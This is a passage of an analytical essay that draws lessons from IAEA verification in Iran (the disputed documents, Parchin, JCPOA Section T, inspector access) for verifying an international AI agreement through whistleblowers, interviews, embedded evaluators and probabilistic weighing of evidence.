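In May 2008 Iran sent the agency a 117-page reply. Iran confirmed that some of the people, places and organisations in the documents were real, but called the documents "forged" and focused on faults in their form and format.

The IAEA answered that the documents were technically consistent with one another and included the everyday correspondence of a working programme. It had questioned the state that supplied them about its forensic tests. More than ten states had also provided material, such as financial and travel records, that matched the documents on dates, people and technical content.

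These are good reasons to rule out a crude forgery. They are weaker evidence against a careful one, because an intelligence service capable of forging a thousand pages would use real names and make the dates agree. Some of the ten states may also have passed on each other's information. If all ten relied on the same original source, an inspector should count them as one source.

Inspectors could check a few details themselves. The documents named three workshops that had made parts for the missile project. In October 2015 inspectors visited the two that were still operating and found that they matched the descriptions. Whoever wrote the documents therefore knew the workshops, but inspectors could not tell from the visits what the workshops had made twelve years earlier. But the agency corrected the location of one explosives experiment, and decided that one piece of its evidence for work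 on a neutron source was weaker than it had thought.

Iran's explanations were sometimes easier to test than documents. Iran had developed detonators that could fire within a millionth of a second of one another, as some nuclear bomb designs require. It said it wanted them to prevent accidents with conventional explosives, and in 2014 it listed five such accidents. The agency found that these did not match the dates of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. Iran later listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. Still, the agency accepted that such detonators have a growing number of civilian and conventional military uses, so Iran's poor explanation did not prove that they were for a nuclear bomb.

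### A building at Parchin

At the Parchin military complex, the agency could compare satellite images, physical samples and Iran's own account. The images indicated that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000. According to other information, Iran had put up a building around the cylinder, which could contain the blast from 70 kg of high explosive. Such a cylinder would be suitable for testing how a bomb compresses its core. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives.

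Inspectors asked for access in February 2012 and got in 43 months later. In the meantime, satellites recorded what looked like Iran covering the building, replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. When the agency's director general entered in September 2015, he found no cylinder. Samples contained no traces of the chemicals Iran said it had stored there, but did contain two particles of processed uranium, too few to establish a link with nuclear material. Iran disputed the satellite images with an aerial photograph, but new images again supported the presence of a cylinder in 2000.

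The IAEA concluded that its evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, but it did not establish what had happened inside. Rebuilding work also weakens the evidence from the samples, because it could have removed traces of stored chemicals as well as traces of an explosives test.

### A ban on weapons research

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Section T of the deal, in the text published by the UN Security Council (2016), banned four kinds of work even if no nuclear material was involved:

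1. designing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices
2. developing or using systems that set off explosives at many points, if they suit a nuclear device
3. developing or using special cameras and X-ray equipment to study such explosions
4. developing or using neutron sources driven by explosives.

A commission of the eight parties could approve the second and third for other purposes, under monitoring. The ban on computer models had no such exception. It is close to what a rival might want from an AI agreement, since it forbids computation based on its subject. The Institute for Science and International Security, which has accused Iran of probable violations, argues that such modelling is easy to disguise with a cover story. Iran had already given such an explanation in 2015, when it told the agency that its modelling of explosives had conventional military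 uses and that it therefore could not discuss the work.

In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, said of Section T that "our tools are limited" and asked the parties for clarification. Russia was reluctant to give the agency new tools to verify Section T. In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, Blanc (2017) defended the arrangement and reported that the agency thought it could do 90 to 95 percent of the job under the Additional Protocol, and that the remaining situations had not yet come up.

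The agency's technical managers wanted Iran to declare its past work and equipment, and the parties to agree on exact specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc expected any such declaration to be incomplete and misleading. He also warned that a list of specifications might in effect permit everything just below the thresholds. The second objection is convincing and applies equally to a cap on training runs.

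Blanc also argued that opponents of the deal inside the US government would have publicised any violation they knew about. They probably would have, but this is better evidence about explosives tests than about computer models, because spies are much less likely to notice computer modelling.

The parties also disagreed about access. Iranian officials said they could keep inspectors out of military sites. Blanc replied that the agency had the right to visit any site and that Iran had sometimes let it into military ones. Under the deal, the agency first had to explain its concern and ask for clarification. If it then requested access, the two sides had 14 days to agree, the commission had another seven to advise on a solution, and Iran had three more to comply. If the commission's members disagreed, five of its eight votes were enough, and the United States, the three European countries and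 the European Union together held five. A delay of 24 days would be long enough for a researcher to delete a computer model, which takes a minute, but it would be hard to remove a centrifuge plant without trace in that time.

### Inspectors on site, and then shut out

Under the deal, Iran also agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors, give them long-term visas and offices at nuclear sites, and grant daily access to its enrichment site at Natanz if the agency asked. An inspector who is there every day can notice an unfamiliar visitor and ask a technician about him the same morning. But these inspectors worked at or near nuclear sites, and someone could run a forbidden computer model at a university.

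That access has almost disappeared. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and another war began in February 2026. In June 2026, after the two sides had signed a memorandum on ending the war, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. But by November, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

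Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten of the International Atomic Energy Agency's significant quantities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency as saying that it can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) adds that inspectors still do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared one day before the bombing began. It also correctly notes that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion.

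Iran's envoy to the IAEA says that blaming his country for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. The title of the Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) gives another Iranian objection. In Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, calls access "Iran's legal obligation".

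Iran also fears espionage. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran has accused Grossi of passing information about its sites to the United States and Israel, though nobody has proved this. In November, Iran's mission in Vienna said that attackers could use inspectors' information to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman's argument about Iraq applies with more force here, because Iran's sites have been bombed. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) is therefore too quick to call Iran's arguments pretexts and to say that a country with nothing to hide would let inspectors in.

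Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would avoid the need to settle what the refusal means. The IAEA's board did something similar in September 2026, when it referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations.

### Witnesses for an AI agreement

Three of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' design for AI verification depend on people.

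| Method | How it would work | Main advantage | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately, and the programme protects and rewards them | Ready to use, with precedents | Few accomplices, or very loyal ones |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices who lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use agents, hacking and intercepted messages | A government may be able to act alone | Secrecy about the sources, so others can't easily check the findings |

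None of these methods requires new chips or sensors, but Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. That is in some tension with their claim that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own.

A small calculation shows why the number of accomplices matters. If n people know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability q, then

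P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose q, the probability that any one person who knows a secret will report it, is 0.01. If 200 people know about the defence minister's hidden cluster, the probability of a report is about 0.87. If only three people know that the ministry has taken the officer out of the decision to fire, it is about 0.03. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a large project than a change in command. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they don't, since one arrest could silence everyone else.

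Witnesses may have good reason to be afraid. The agency identified Fakhrizadeh in 2011 as the head of Iran's suspected weapons work, and assassins killed him near Tehran in November 2020. Intelligence services already knew who he was, so the agency's report probably did not cause his death. But a scientist whom inspectors want to interview today will remember the killing and also know what his own government might do to him.

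Testimony is more informative when giving it puts the witness at risk. If the colonel admits to foreign inspectors that her approval is a formality, she may go to prison, so they should take the admission seriously unless she has some other reason to embarrass the ministry. Saying that she makes the decisions herself is weaker evidence, because that is what her superiors want to hear.

### Outsiders inside AI companies

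Companies can also let outsiders watch decisions as they happen. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. If one had been working at OpenAI that July, she could have asked who decided to resume cyber tests a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. The METR and Redwood researchers arrived only after the attack.

An embedded evaluator would need permission to attend the relevant meetings, speak to staff without a manager present and report what she learned. A company that only pledges this access can withdraw it, so a law that compels the company would be stronger. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, but a US state has no power to audit a foreign defence ministry, so a law like this would not help an inspector who wants to question a colonel there.

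On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That assessment would not cover the customer's purpose or chain of command, so the ministry's model could pass if it picked targets exactly as its designers intended. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

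The accord does not legally bind the companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a writer who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government. According to the writer, the companies said only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but that they "will" meet regularly and set standards.

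Outsiders who stay long may lose their independence. An evaluator whose salary or next contract depends on the company has a reason to avoid conflict with it, and after two years she may also have friends there. Iran did not pay the IAEA's inspectors, but it had some influence over who came. It had agreed to generally accept inspectors from countries it had diplomatic relations with, which did not include the United States. An AI agreement could pay evaluators from a common fund and rotate them regularly, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company worked.

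### One job, three pieces of evidence

Suppose the rival's inspectors want to know who decided what the ministry's chips did early on 14 March. They obtain three pieces of evidence.

1. **A log entry.** At 00:10 the account imaging-02 submitted 9,000 photographs for analysis, and somebody cancelled the job. A second job, with 4,000 photographs, ran from 02:00 to 05:30.
2. **An order.** At 01:40 the colonel's card signed an order to search for a missing trawler and send the results to the coastguard. The order excludes the waters around a foreign naval base.
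3. **An interview.** An analyst who does not know what the inspectors have seen says that the colonel rejected the first request because it included the naval base.

The log could reflect a software fault. The colonel could have signed the order without reading it, and the analyst could be repeating a story his superiors taught him. But together the three items support the conclusion that the colonel decided what the job would cover and meant it as a rescue search. The analyst's account explains both the cancelled job and the wording of the order, and the log confirms that the second job was smaller. The inspectors could also ask the coastguard whether a trawler was missing.

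Suppose an inspector starts with a probability of 0.5 that this conclusion is true and wants to reach 0.9. She judges the log entry and the order each twice as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false, and the interview three times as likely. The log entry or the order alone would raise the probability to 0.67, and the interview alone would raise it to 0.75. If the three are independent, their ratios multiply to 12, and the probability rises to about 0.92.

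But a dishonest ministry might have staged all three. If s is the probability that it did so perfectly, then

combined ratio = 1 / [s + (1 − s) / 12]

With s = 0.2, the ratio falls to 3.75 and the probability to about 0.79. Better evidence of the same kind would not help much, because a perfect performance would still look genuine. Even if the 12 became a million, the probability would not exceed about 0.83.

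The inspector therefore gains more by making the evidence harder to stage. She could wait until the ministry has deposited its sealed records, choose at random one of the nights they cover, and interview the analyst before anyone can tell him which night she chose. The night would have to be recent, or he might not remember it. If these precautions reduced s to 0.02, the probability would return to about 0.91, but only for that one job.
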